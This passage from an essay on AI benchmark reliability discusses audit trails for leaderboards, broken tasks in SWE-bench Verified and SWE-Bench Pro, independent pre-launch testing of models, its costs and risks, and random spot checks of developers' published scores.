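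Law mostly acts after a misleading score has spread, so some researchers want stricter standards before publication. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Every published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, which test requirements the model was not told about, and what the maintainers did about leaked answers. If part of the benchmark was cleaner than the rest, that part would also get its own score.

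His main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured the best models properly. Some tests rejected correct solutions over details such as a function's name, and others checked for behaviour the task description didn't mention. Models might also have seen the answers in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later OpenAI audited the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, found about 30% of them broken and withdrew the recommendation.

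By then the top score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model with 80.3% must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. Its training data may have included the solutions, its code may have happened to meet the hidden requirements, or the tests may have been too easy to pass. A second score on the sound tasks alone would help show how much the broken tasks affected the result. But OpenAI didn't publish the list of broken tasks, so outsiders can't calculate that score.

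Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing how it had built or checked the test. Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench. No outsider can check these numbers, and an audit trail written by the same company would only partly solve the problem.

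One objection to the proposal is that a small academic group can't afford a review like the one of SWE-Bench Pro, in which five software engineers checked each task that OpenAI had flagged. AI models can now do the first pass, as they did in Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath, which makes the proposal more realistic than it would have been two years ago. Another objection is that explaining what a hidden test requires could help developers tune their models to it. A maintainer can reduce that risk by publishing full details only for public tasks and totals for private ones.

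The audit trail also mostly covers the benchmark, but many disputes are about how the developer ran the model on it. A complete record of FrontierMath's problems would not have revealed how much computation OpenAI used for o3's 25% score. The norm would work better alongside a record of the run, like the one the STREAM checklist requests.

### Outside testers for every launch score

A more ambitious proposal would have independent organisations run every benchmark that appears in a model release. The developer would submit the model at least a week before launch, and the testers would commit to publishing the results on launch day. A company could ask the testers to use its own harness, provided they also ran a standard one and published both scores. Several funders would pay the testers, so that no company could control a tester by withdrawing its money.

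Supporters compare this with the crash tests that Euro NCAP has run on new cars since 1997. Car makers take part voluntarily because buyers look at the ratings. The comparison is good on incentives but weaker on access, because a crash tester can buy a car from a dealer, while a model tester needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before launch and has to trust that customers will get the same one.

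*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation, a US government programme in which NIST tests models on data that isn't available elsewhere. The programme is voluntary and will grow in four phases, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. NIST has warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. The tests will produce new scores from a neutral source, but they won't confirm the ones in a developer's launch table.

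The cost of testing everything depends heavily on the benchmarks. If each one cost as much as Artificial Analysis's run of Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, running 25 benchmarks once would cost about $55,000. At the average price of ARC Prize's Astra runs, it would cost about $750,000. Repeating the runs and testing rival models would multiply those totals. A leading developer could easily pay, but a small one might have to drop most of its benchmarks.

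A week may also be too short. ARC Prize didn't have time to test Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort before its launch, and that was for only one benchmark. Developers would resist a longer wait, especially if a competitor was about to release a model. They also often change a model in the last days before release, and each change could invalidate part of the test.

The effect on the risk of leaked questions is mixed. The developer would no longer need its own copy of the questions and answers, which would have prevented much of the suspicion about o3. But the questions would still pass through its servers during the test. A few testing organisations would hold the private questions for many benchmarks, so one break-in could ruin them all.

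The most serious objection is that such a system would give a few evaluators too much power. They would decide which benchmarks counted and under what conditions, and those decisions can change a score greatly. OpenAI was free to run the public ARC-AGI-3 games itself and publish the result, which is how it discovered how much the official harness lowered Sol's score. Artificial Analysis at first scored Llama 4 Scout seven points too low because of how it read the model's answers. Errors like these would be harder to find and correct if one approved organisation alone decided the scores. Developers should therefore stay free to publish their own scores, with a compulsory label like MLPerf's.

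Spot checks would avoid much of the cost and delay. A developer would publish its table as it does now, and an outside tester would then rerun a few scores chosen at random. If the table has 25 scores, five of them badly inflated, and the tester checks five, the chance of picking at least one inflated score is 71%. If only one score is inflated, the chance falls to 20%, so the tester should always include the headline result and choose the rest at random. The developer would have to provide its settings for any score on request, and since it couldn't know which scores the tester would choose, it would need to keep good records for all of them.
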